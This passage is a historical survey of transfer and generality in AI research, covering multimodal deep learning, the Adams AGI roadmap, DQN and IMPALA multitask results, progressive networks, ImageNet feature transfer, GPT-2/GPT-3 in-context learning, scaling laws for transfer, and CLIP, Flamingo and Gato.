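Ng and another group of colleagues, including Ngiam and Khosla, tested transfer between senses directly in *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2011). They used recordings of people speaking letters and digits. The sound and the lip movements carry related information, but the raw data look nothing alike.

The researchers first trained their system on unlabelled recordings with both sound and video, so that it could learn a shared internal representation of the two. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the digits 0 to 9 from sound alone and tested it on silent video of speakers' lips. They also did the reverse, training the classifier on video and testing it on sound. The test speakers were not in the training set, and random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

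The team compared two ways of finding a shared code. The first was canonical correlation analysis, an established statistical technique that transforms two sets of data so that they correlate as strongly as possible. The researchers applied it to the raw data and to features that neural networks had learned from each sense separately. The second was their own deep autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct both sound and video, sometimes from both and sometimes from only one.

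| Method | Trained on sound, tested on video | Trained on video, tested on sound |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation analysis on raw data | 41.9% | 42.9% |
| Correlation analysis on learned features | 57.3% | 91.7% |
| Deep autoencoder | 30.7% | 24.3% |

Every method beat guessing, so what the classifier learned from one sense carried over to the other. But the deep autoencoder did worst, and the best results came from combining learned features with the older technique. The 91.7% was well above the 68.7% reached by the best classifier that the team both trained and tested on video. The digits are much easier to tell apart by sound than by lip movements, and a classifier that had learned its labels from lip movements could still use the clearer signal.

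The experiment depended on recordings that paired the two senses. The system had already learned which sounds go with which lip movements, and it transferred only the names of the digits. A person might connect a heard word with a seen one in the same way, but the method needs plenty of paired data.

In a separate comparison, using sound during the first stage of learning made the system better at reading lips, even though it later had only video. Adding video did not improve the recognition of clear speech, but it helped when the researchers added noise. A second sense was useful mainly when the first supplied poor information. The system was still narrow, because it could only recognise spoken letters and digits.

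### A roadmap based on child development

The researchers who wanted to build AGI had a much broader set of tests in mind. A group of them met at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, and Adams and colleagues published the resulting roadmap in 2012. They hoped a common set of milestones would let researchers compare results from projects with very different designs.

Adams and colleagues began with a list that John Laird, co-author of the UCTBot study, had drawn up with Robert Wray. It contains eight characteristics of suitable agents, tasks and environments, and twelve requirements for the system's design. The first requirement, that new tasks should not need reprogramming, originally called for a fixed structure for all tasks. Adams's group changed it so that a system could alter its own structure as it developed, as long as no programmer did this for it. Other requirements include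 using symbols, holding beliefs that do not depend on what the system currently perceives, learning continuously in small steps, and using modality-specific knowledge, which is tied to particular senses. The environment must be open, so that a system cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events. The group expected these conditions to exclude most narrow approaches from the start.

They based the milestones on the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of childhood. Infants up to age two develop perception and movement. From two to six, children learn to represent things in their minds, including through language, but cannot yet coordinate these representations logically. Older children master basic logic and arithmetic, and adolescents begin to reason about hypothetical situations. A second axis, based on Lev Vygotsky's work, represented growing engagement with other people and with cultural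 tools such as books and calculators. The group placed seven scenarios on this map.

| Scenario | What the system has to do | Senses and body |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games, including ones its developers have not seen | Screen, sound and a controller |
| Preschool | Build with blocks, play with balls, talk and act out roles | A robot or virtual body |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass its tests | Text and pictures |
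| Stories and scenes | Retell a story in another form, or put a film into words | Text, pictures, film or theatre |
| High school | Learn from textbooks and take part in a real class | An avatar that receives symbols |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | A robot |
| Employment test | Learn any of the jobs that people do for pay | Whatever the job needs |

The group did not insist on senses at every stage. In the high-school scenario, the system would not have to process video or recognise speech. Equipment in the classroom would convert events into symbols, and hidden human helpers could do this where the equipment failed. Adams and colleagues wanted to let people study reasoning without waiting for others to solve vision.

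Some of the preschool tasks do not require senses either. In one, Ben moves a ball to a different box while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to say where Sam will think the ball is. An examiner can put the problem in writing, so a system trained only on text could attempt it.

The coffee test came from a remark by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot could ever walk into a strange house and make a cup of coffee. In the roadmap's version, the robot knocks, explains itself, finds the kitchen and the equipment, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but not receive physical help. The group estimated that a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice. They thought cheating would be extremely difficult, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn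 any similar household chore. This is a version of the prediction that only general AI will be able to do certain tasks, and it could be wrong, because a robot might make coffee in most houses but be unable to do the laundry.

The employment test came from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who argued in 2005 that machines with human-level AI would necessarily be able to do most of the tasks people are paid to do. The reverse does not follow, since thousands of specialised machines might together do the same work. Counting the jobs machines can do therefore doesn't show whether human-level AI has been achieved. For this reason, Nilsson wanted researchers to aim for a single kind of system that could be taught any job.

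Adams and colleagues recognised the same weakness in their own roadmap, because engineers could pass a long list of tests by writing a separate program for each and adding a switch to choose between them. To make this harder, they proposed a few dozen fairly broad tasks in a setting not fixed in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. They also included tasks that measured learning itself, such as one in which a system had to learn to build a pyramid of blocks faster when given spoken instructions as well as demonstrations and rewards. The DARPA experiments had made the same kind of comparison.

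### The order in which abilities arrive

The map runs from an infant's perception and movement to adult work. Adams and colleagues said explicitly that they were not imposing an order, though the map is easy to read as a forecast. Researchers in deep learning and developmental robotics often wanted to start with perception and movement, while those who worked with logic preferred to start with language and inference, and the group did not want to favour either. Voss was less neutral, and called early work on language or formal logic "a costly sideshow". Harnad's argument also favours starting with perception, since it makes symbols depend on it.

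The roboticist Hans Moravec had already observed the opposite pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because animals' brains have been evolving to do them for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is more recent, and people do it slowly and badly, so it seems harder than it is. If this is right, the age at which a child learns a skill is a poor guide to how hard it is to build into a machine.

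The evidence available in 2012 fitted Moravec's observation better than the childhood order. Deep Blue and Watson had beaten human champions, but Adams and colleagues wrote that such systems lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old, and they listed vision and fine motor control among the unsolved problems. They proposed measuring progress by the share of human areas of competence in which a system performed well, with half representing very substantial progress and 90% being close to the goal. The same evidence makes this measure doubtful, because the remaining 10% might take longer than all the rest if it consisted of what infants learn first.

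A defender of the childhood order could answer that Deep Blue and Watson were narrow, and that a general system would still have to start from perception. Settling this would take a broad system that had not begun with senses or a body, which could then be compared with later models that handle images and robot control.

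## From one network per task to one network for many, 2012 to 2023

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, eventually produced a broad system that had not begun with senses or a body. For most of the 2010s, that had seemed unlikely. Deep learning networks broke records in image recognition from 2012 and in games soon afterwards, but each trained network did one job. When researchers tried to teach one network several jobs, it often did each of them worse.

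### One method and a new network for every game

DeepMind's program DQN, short for deep Q-network, learned to play games from the Atari 2600, an early home console. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the method on seven games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended it to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). The program received the screen image, the score, the number of possible actions and, in some games, the number of lives left, but no information about what the actions did.

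For each available action, DQN estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting slightly less. Suppose that firing a gun earns one point, and that the network's estimate for the best next action is 10. With a discount of 1% per step, firing should be worth 1 + 0.99 × 10, or 10.9. If the network's current estimate for firing is 9, training moves it a little towards 10.9. After millions of such corrections, the program can play well by choosing the action with the highest estimate. Training on consecutive screens is unstable because they are so similar, so DQN stores its recent experience and learns from random samples of it.

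DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games, and on 29 it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. Mnih and colleagues chose its settings using five games and kept them for the other 44, which is good evidence that the method was general. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* called the program a "general purpose learning agent".

However, DQN was a general method that produced 49 narrow systems. Mnih and colleagues trained a different network on each game, from scratch, for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, while the human tester practised for about two hours. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

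AlphaZero repeated the pattern with board games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) took a Go program and removed the parts that relied on features of Go. For instance, the Go program had rotated and reflected the board to get extra training positions, which does not work in chess because pawns only move forward. The new version overtook a champion chess program after four hours of training and a champion shogi program in under two, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. In 100-game matches, the fully trained networks lost no games to the chess program and eight to the shogi program.

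AlphaZero is evidence against the prediction that work on narrow systems cannot lead to anything general, because a method built for one game worked on others once its makers simplified it. But only the method was general, since each game still needed its own network.

### Several games in one network

The obvious next step was to train one network on several games at once. *Policy Distillation* (2015) describes an attempt to do this with DQN, switching games after every episode and giving each game its own output layer. The network still generally played worse than DQN did when trained on a single game. *Actor-Mimic* (2015) reports similar trouble with eight games. Both papers proposed training an expert network for each game, then training a single network to copy the experts. This produces one network that plays several games, but each game is still first learned separately.

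Joint training can fail because the games share the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A change that improves play in one game may worsen play in another. If the network trains on the games one after another, learning the second can erase its skill at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks, but that leaves less of the network free to learn new ones. *Progress & Compress* (2018) reports an experiment in which two versions of this remedy reduced final performance on Atari games by over 40% on average, an example of negative transfer.

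The largest test of the period was in *IMPALA* (2018), for which DeepMind trained one network on 57 Atari games together. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the network averaged 176.9%. Separate networks for each game, trained with the same basic method and the same amount of play per game, averaged 957.6%. A few games that allow very high scores inflate both averages. The single network's median was 59.7%, so it scored no more than about 60% of the human level on half of the games.

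The same method gave the opposite result on 30 tasks set in a three-dimensional virtual world, where one network for all the tasks averaged 46.5% and 30 separate networks averaged 44.5%. With an extra tuning procedure the single network reached 49.4%, but the separate networks did not get it, so the smaller gap is the fairer comparison. The single network did better than the separate ones on tasks such as following instructions and playing laser tag.

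These 30 tasks had more in common than the Atari games, which differ greatly in appearance and rules. But some Atari games may also be similar enough that training on one improves performance on another. In *Multi-task learning with deep model based reinforcement learning* (2016), a model trained on three games did as well on Pong and Demon Attack as models trained on each alone, and considerably better on Breakout, where the player hits a ball with a paddle, as in Pong.

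### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, tried to get the benefits of transfer without the forgetting. They trained a network, called a column, on the first game and then froze its weights. For the second game they added a new column with random weights, and connected it to the old one so that it could use what the old column had learned. Each further game got another column with connections to all the earlier ones. In simplified form, the output of layer i in column k is:

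`h(i,k) = f( W · h(i-1,k) + sum over earlier columns j of U_j · h(i-1,j) )`

The first term is the input from the layer below in the same column, and the sum is the input from the layer below in each earlier column. W and U_j are weights, and f replaces negative values with zero. Training on the new game changes only the new column's weights, including those on its connections to the old columns, so the system cannot forget what it learned before. The new column can learn to ignore old features that are useless.

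Rusu and colleagues trained columns on up to three games and then tested transfer to 12 others. They measured the average score over all of training, as a percentage of what a network trained only on the target game achieved.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the target game only | 100% | 100% |
| Retraining only the last layer of a network from another game | 41% | 21% |
| Retraining the whole of that network (fine-tuning) | 133% | 110% |
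| Progressive network with four columns | 141% | 116% |

Progressive networks showed positive transfer on eight of the 12 games and negative transfer on two, while fine-tuning helped on only five. The poor result from retraining only the last layer suggests that features learned for one game transferred poorly to another unless the network could change them. Transfer was also worst when the new column used only the old columns' visual features, and best when it added some of its own.

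Progressive networks modestly outperformed fine-tuning, but their number of weights grew with the square of the number of games, although much of the added capacity went unused. Somebody also had to tell the system which game it was playing so that it could use the right column. A progressive network could accumulate skills but needed further training to take up an unfamiliar task.

### What ImageNet features carried over

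Transfer worked better with photographs. ImageNet is a collection of labelled images, and the version used in a 2012 competition had about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. Researchers soon found they could reuse parts of networks trained on it.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured transfer layer by layer. They split the categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on A. They copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network did worse than one trained entirely on B, the copied layers might be too specific to A.

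The first two layers, which detect simple features such as edges and patches of colour, transferred almost perfectly. Performance dropped more noticeably once the researchers copied four or more layers. Part of the drop occurred because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the retrained layers could not recover. This part also appeared when the researchers copied layers from a network trained on B itself, so the change of task did not cause it. But when they copied six or seven layers, most of the loss occurred because the features were specialised for A.

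The researchers then put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other. Transfer became worse, though features from the distant half were still better than random ones. *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014) also found, across 15 visual tasks, that transfer depended on how close the new task was to the original. Transfer could still work beyond everyday photographs, and *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, a 2025 review by Carvalho and Lampinen, lists medical diagnosis among the early successes, along with scene recognition.

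When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers continue to learn, the new network outperformed one trained on B alone by an average of 1.6%. They had not expected this, since B had about 645,000 images of its own. Pretraining gave engineers a better starting point for building narrow systems, but they still needed labelled examples for each new task and had to train a network for it.

### Predicting text as a mixture of tasks

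Language researchers worked in much the same way in 2018. They pretrained a network on a large body of text and then fine-tuned a copy for each task, usually with thousands of labelled examples or more. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) showed that fine-tuning was not always necessary. OpenAI had trained the paper's model, GPT-2, only to predict the next piece of text on millions of web pages.

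The method could work because ordinary text contains many tasks. When a web page gives an English sentence and then its French translation, a network that can translate will predict the French words better. If a page lists quiz questions with answers, knowing the answers helps. Predicting the end of a detective story may require working out who did it. Nobody has to label these tasks or design a reward for each, whereas the Atari researchers relied on each game's score. Carvalho and Lampinen describe internet language as effectively "a broad mixture of many tasks".

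Different kinds of text also share words, grammar and facts, so what a network learns from one is often useful for another. This probably helps explain why a single network could learn so many language tasks, whereas Atari games interfered with each other. Size must have mattered too, since GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while IMPALA's larger design had 1.6 million.

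*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* argues that ordinary multitask training would need far more labelled datasets than researchers could easily produce. The paper's model, GPT-2, scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, using a measure of overlap with the correct answers. It matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using CoQA's more than 127,000 training examples. It could also translate a little between English and French, although OpenAI had tried to remove non-English text from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

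GPT-2 was broad, but it was not very good at most of these tasks. It answered only 4% of questions correctly on the Natural Questions test, and within about a year the best specialised system was more than 35 points ahead of it on CoQA. OpenAI then built a much larger network of the same kind.

### In-context learning step by step

The larger network was GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how well it could do a task from a few examples in its prompt. One of their tasks used words whose last few letters had moved to the front. A short prompt of this kind might be:

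```
dengar = garden
owwind = window
netpla = planet
ketbas =
```

The software first divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network processes them together and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The three earlier lines all have a scrambled word on the left and the real word on the right, so a network that has learned to continue patterns should give a high probability to the beginning of "basket" after the last equals sign. The software chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

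The network's weights do not change. The examples affect the answer only as part of the input. If the user deletes them, their effect is gone, and someone else can use the same network to translate sentences. Fine-tuning would change the weights and produce a separate version for each task.

Brown and colleagues called a prompt with several examples few-shot, one with a single example one-shot, and one with only an instruction zero-shot. On the moved-letter task, GPT-3 got about 4% right with no examples, 22% with one and 38% with 100. The task is harder for a language model than it looks, because a token usually contains several letters and the network does not receive them separately.

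In-context learning mattered to the debate about generality because critics had argued that learning from a few examples required more than recognising patterns. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that they took older systems' failure at this as evidence that people also rely on building models of the world. GPT-3 acquired the ability through training to predict text, which weakened their argument but does not show that people learn in the same way.

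### GPT-3's results in 2020

GPT-3 had a similar design to GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and some from books and Wikipedia. A prompt could contain up to 2,048 tokens, which was usually enough for 10 to 100 examples of a task.

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
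| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0%, best earlier system |
| TriviaQA: answer trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0%, fine-tuned system with document search |
| Natural Questions: answer factual questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5%, fine-tuned system with document search |
| HellaSwag: choose how a text continues | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% | 85.6%, fine-tuned system |
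| Remove random characters from inside a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% | None |
| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% | 57%, average applicant |

These scores were remarkable in 2020 for a system without fine-tuning, though later models have scored far higher. The system beat specialised systems on some tests but was well behind them on others. The examples in the prompt helped greatly on the artificial word puzzles but hardly at all on HellaSwag.

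Larger models also made better use of examples. On LAMBADA, a format with worked examples reduced the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and improved GPT-3's by about 10%. Larger models were also better at arithmetic. A model with 13 billion parameters got only about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right, but GPT-3 got 100% of the additions and 98.9% of the subtractions right.

GPT-3 often failed at tasks that seem no harder for people than the ones it could do. It could not reverse the letters of a word, did little better than chance at judging whether two sentences used a word in the same sense, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese would melt in a fridge. Brown and colleagues thought its lack of contact with the physical world might be part of the problem, and suggested adding images. Still, GPT-3 was already a general system using text alone.

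Users soon needed to give models fewer examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* credits this particularly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that uses people's preferences between answers to guide the model. By the time of GPT-4 in 2023, users could often ask for what they wanted without giving any examples.

### How much data pretraining replaces

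GPT-3's scores did not show how much of its performance on a task came from learning about other things. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this for one case, transfer from ordinary English text to Python code. They trained some networks only on Python, and pretrained others on text before fine-tuning them on Python. For each pretrained network, they calculated how much more Python a network of the same size trained only on Python would have needed to predict code equally well.

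They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python data were scarce, it fitted a simple formula:

`D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β`

D_F is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode words and positions. For transfer from text, the fitted constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38, or about 142 million characters. By this formula, pretraining on English was equivalent to some 475 times as much Python as the network received. Hernandez and colleagues measured a figure closer to 1,000 in an example with these same values, so the formula is better treated as a guide to the order of magnitude.

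With ten times as much Python, the formula gives about 215 million characters, only 72 times what the network received. Pretraining therefore helps most when data for the new task are scarce. It also helps larger networks more. Under this law, making a network ten times larger increases transfer about as much as using 100 times more fine-tuning data.

The researchers checked whether Python hidden in the English text could explain the transfer. In their larger networks, the transfer matched what they would expect if about 0.3% of the text had been Python. They then added that much Python to the text. If hidden code were the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python, but the amount increased 4.5 times, so they concluded that most of the original effect was real transfer.

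Pretraining could also hurt performance. Networks of one million parameters did better when trained from scratch if they had more than about 100 million characters of Python to learn from. Some of the pretrained networks never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues called this form of negative transfer ossification. They found it in small networks with plentiful data and thought large networks might behave differently.

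They also used the law to suggest why GPT-3 could learn from prompts. A network of its size, pretrained on text and shown a single character of Python, should perform like one trained from scratch on 370 million characters. With 300 characters of examples, that figure would be 2.8 times as large. They called the estimate speculative because it applied the law to a network about 100 times larger than any they had tested and treated examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data.

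Later work has not settled on one formula. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and varied the amount of pretraining. Its formula includes a "transfer gap", the part of the difference between two kinds of data that no amount of pretraining on the first can remove. The researchers were not confident that any existing theory could identify the correct formula. In vision, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that performance on new tasks depended most on the amount of pretraining data, then on model size, and then on the amount of fine-tuning data. The finding that transfer grows predictably with scale seems more reliable than the constants for Python, but it is unlikely to hold for every pair of tasks.

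### How this differs from the earlier transfer tests

Hernandez and colleagues made the same basic comparison as DARPA's transfer experiments, but their method also offers a way to compare distances between tasks, which those experiments lacked. They interpret α as a measure of this distance, with smaller values for closer kinds of data. When half of the pretraining data consisted of code in other programming languages, α fell from 0.18 to 0.096. This interpretation is still only a suggestion, because they measured just these two cases, both with Python as the target.

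In the tests of GPT-3, the source was its entire training data rather than a single task. Comparing GPT-3 with an untrained copy would be pointless, because a network with random weights produces nonsense whatever the prompt. The difference between GPT-3's scores with and without examples in the prompt shows what the examples contributed, but not what GPT-3 carried over from one domain to another.

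GPT-3 also had to draw on relevant training data without being told which web pages to use, whereas Hinrichs and Forbus's evaluator had supplied a suitable source game. This is an advance, but it makes the transfer harder to study, because researchers cannot easily tell which parts of the training data were responsible for an answer.

The greatest difficulty is showing that a task is new. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a programming error left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues then looked for test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. On a quarter of the tests, this flagged more than half the items. Many were false alarms, or cases where the training data contained a passage but not the questions about it. In most cases, excluding the flagged items barely changed GPT-3's scores.

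"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports a search of GPT-3's training data for the arithmetic test problems, which found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions and two of 2,000 subtractions. This makes it unlikely that GPT-3 had memorised the answers. But the search could only find copies of the same problems, and a test of transfer would need to measure how much practice at similar arithmetic the training data contained.

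### The interpolation dispute

Many critics concluded that such models only interpolate between cases in their training data. On this view, a prompt helps the model identify a task it already knows, and the model looks general because its training covered so much, but it will fail when a task is truly new. This is close to Goertzel's description of language models as "closed-scope" systems.

Brown and colleagues left this possibility open. They described a range from recognising a task seen in training to learning one from scratch, and thought that GPT-3's place on it probably varied by task. They put translation near recognition, since no one could learn French from a prompt. They put the word puzzles near learning from scratch, because GPT-3 could rarely solve them without examples and people seldom write such puzzles on the web.

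"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) also tested whether GPT-3 could use a made-up word in a sentence after being given its definition. One such word was the verb "to screeg", which meant to swing a sword at something. GPT-3 generally used the words correctly. The words were new, but the training data must have contained many definitions followed by examples of use, so whether this counts as a new task depends on how broadly one describes it.

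Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models on artificial tasks and keeping a complete record of the training data. Two studies from 2023 did this with transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained models to predict a number from several others. Each task had a different hidden linear rule, which the model could work out from examples in the prompt.

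When the researchers trained the model on only a few rules, it treated every new prompt as if it followed one of them. Once the number of rules passed a threshold, the model began to solve prompts with rules it had never seen, almost as well as the best statistical method for the whole family of rules. More diverse training tasks could therefore change what the model learned, from a list of known rules to something like a procedure for finding rules.

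In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture of several families of mathematical functions. Given examples from one of these families, the models identified the family and predicted further values almost as well as models trained on it alone. But they did badly on functions that combined two families and belonged to neither, even though they could handle each part separately.

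The two findings are compatible because the new rules in the first study belonged to the family used in training, while the combined functions in the second did not. Together they suggest that varied training can produce real generalisation within a family of tasks without extending it to other families. This is a more precise version of the interpolation objection, and more useful because researchers can test it.

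A defender of language models can reply that these were small networks trained on a few kinds of function. The web contains a vast range of tasks, including many that combine others, such as writing a poem about chemistry or a legal argument in the form of a letter. A model trained on it might learn both individual skills and how to combine them. The artificial experiments cannot show whether this happens, because their training data contained no such combinations.

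Some evidence supports the reply. Carvalho and Lampinen describe a 2024 study by Misra and Mahowald, who removed certain grammatical constructions from the training text of language models. The models could still handle the missing constructions by combining parts of simpler ones, but only if related constructions had appeared in the training text with enough different words. This fits Raventós's finding that diversity matters. Because the researchers controlled the training data, their result is stronger evidence of generalisation than a high score on an ordinary test.

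Carvalho and Lampinen also cite reinforcement learning agents trained on billions of tasks, which learned new ones in the same domain about as efficiently as people. They report that what a network learns from text can, after further training, help it with very different tasks, including video games, which would be far transfer by almost any standard. They are arguing for training on varied, realistic data, so they concentrate on examples where it worked. But the examples are enough to reject the strongest version of the objection, that such models can only reproduce tasks they have already encountered.

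A weaker version of the claim, that generalisation becomes less reliable as tasks move further from the training data, is still plausible, and most of the evidence from ImageNet onwards agrees with it. But it is useful for forecasting only if someone can measure that distance before running the test. Otherwise a critic can explain any success by saying that the data must have included something similar, and a defender can blame any failure on a lack of scale.

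People in this dispute also mix up what a system can do with how efficiently it learned to do it. GPT-3 processed far more text in training than a person encounters in a lifetime. François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so under his definition the amount of training text counts heavily against GPT-3. A forecaster who wants to know which jobs a model can do may care much less about that amount if the training data cover those jobs.

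## Adding images, sound and robot control, 2021 to 2026

GPT-3 was already broad with text alone. This fits poorly with the expectation that general ability needs several senses, which implies that a system must combine text with sight, sound or action before it becomes broad, or at least that it will stall until it does. When OpenAI's researchers turned to images the following year, they took the success of text as their model. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) observed that computer vision still relied on hand-labelled collections such as ImageNet, and asked whether text from the web could change vision as it had changed language processing.

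Adding a modality lets a model handle a new kind of input or output, so that a chatbot can read a menu from a photograph, for example. It may also produce transfer, where training on one modality improves performance in another. Showing transfer requires a comparison with a model trained without the other modality, because a demonstration of a model describing a picture shows only that it can process images.

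### An early model with several modalities

Researchers had trained single networks on several kinds of data well before GPT-3. In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) trained one network on eight tasks: recognising speech, classifying ImageNet pictures, captioning photographs, parsing the grammar of English sentences, and four translation tasks. Small sub-networks, one for each kind of data, converted inputs into a common format, and a shared body did most of the computation. They compared the network's accuracy on some of the tasks with that of networks trained on one task each.

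| Task | Trained on this task only | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 23% | 41% |
| ImageNet | 67% | 66% |
| English to German | 71% | 72% |
| Parsing | 97% | 98% |

Tasks with little data improved the most, while performance on ImageNet fell only slightly. Adding just ImageNet to the parsing task raised the share of completely correct parses from 11.7% to 12.7%, although pictures contain no grammar. Training on all eight tasks raised it to 14.5%. Kaiser and colleagues suggested that these different tasks share some basic computations. However, the eight-task network had 240 specialised sub-networks, compared with 60 in the single-task networks, so its extra size may explain part of the gain.

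The network performed well below the best specialised systems of the time and could do nothing outside its eight tasks, so handling pictures, sound and text had not made it general. GPT-3 could do a far wider range of tasks with text alone, but it was also far larger and learned from much more varied data, which probably mattered more than the number of types of input.

### Matching images to captions

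To build CLIP, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million captioned images from the web and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A batch of four captioned images has 16 possible pairs of image and caption, and four of them are correct. Training makes the embeddings more similar in the four correct pairs and less similar in the other 12. CLIP's batches contained 32,768 images, which gives over a billion possible pairs.

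The researchers had first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption. Matching images to whole captions was about 12 times as efficient for learning to recognise ImageNet's categories, presumably because people can describe the same picture in many ways.

To classify a picture, a user gives CLIP the names of the possible categories, and the software picks the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet without using any of the labelled examples that ResNet-50 had learned from. A 2017 attempt to classify ImageNet pictures without those examples had reached 11.5% accuracy. CLIP could often take on a new task with just a list of category names, unlike the earlier networks that reused ImageNet features.

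CLIP could only measure how well a text fits an image, though. It could not write a caption or answer an open question.

### Feeding images to a language model

DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) overcame this limit by adding vision to an existing language model. The team started with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on text and an image network trained, much like CLIP, to match images with captions, and froze the weights of both. A new component summarises each image or video as 64 vectors, and extra layers inserted into the language model use these vectors to predict the next word.

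Adding untrained layers to a finished model would normally disrupt it, so the researchers multiplied the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α is an adjustable number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) is zero, the system at first behaves exactly like the original language model. As training changes α, visual information begins to affect the predictions.

A user could then prompt Flamingo with a few images and answers, just as users prompted GPT-3 with text examples. Given 32 examples, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems on six of 16 tests. On one test of questions about images, it scored 57.8, compared with 54.4 for a system fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples. On another, it scored 67.6, compared with 80.2 for a system fine-tuned on 444,000 examples.

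Flamingo is unusually clear evidence about the order in which abilities arrived. Its language model finished training before it was connected to images, and its weights did not change afterwards, so images cannot have made the language model general. Instead, visual tasks could now use the facts and the in-context learning that the model had acquired from text.

### One network for tokens of every kind

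A more thorough way to join modalities is to convert everything into one kind of sequence and train a single network on it. DeepMind's Gato did this for text, images and control. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software turns words into tokens, cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and assigns each continuous quantity, such as the force at a robot's joint, to one of 1,024 bins. Button presses are already whole numbers, so they don't need binning. The network learns to predict the next piece of text or the next action, mostly by imitating recordings of specialist programs. To control a robot, the network receives an observation and produces the tokens of an action. The robot carries out the action and supplies the next observation.

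Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, captioning, conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 of them. That makes it a general system by the definition used so far, although its conversation was often superficial or wrong. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 of 51. Reed and colleagues expected a larger Gato to do better, but kept it small so it could control a robot in real time.

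DeepMind also tested whether Gato's pretraining helped it learn new tasks. It withheld four tasks from training, pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different data, and fine-tuned each on a few demonstrations of the withheld tasks. Pretraining only on text and images helped with collecting apples in a three-dimensional world that looks fairly natural. It made no difference to balancing a pole on a cart and harmed performance on an assembly task. Neither task used images. On Atari boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to do best. A single network could take in all these kinds of data, but pretraining on text and images helped with only one of the four tasks.

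Developers have since trained much larger networks on text and images together from the start, a method called early fusion. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Shukor and colleagues, who trained 457 image-text models with various designs. Early fusion worked better in small models, but the designs performed similarly in large ones. How engineers connect the modalities may therefore matter less than it seemed when Flamingo and Gato appeared.

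### Frozen transformers and the learning rate

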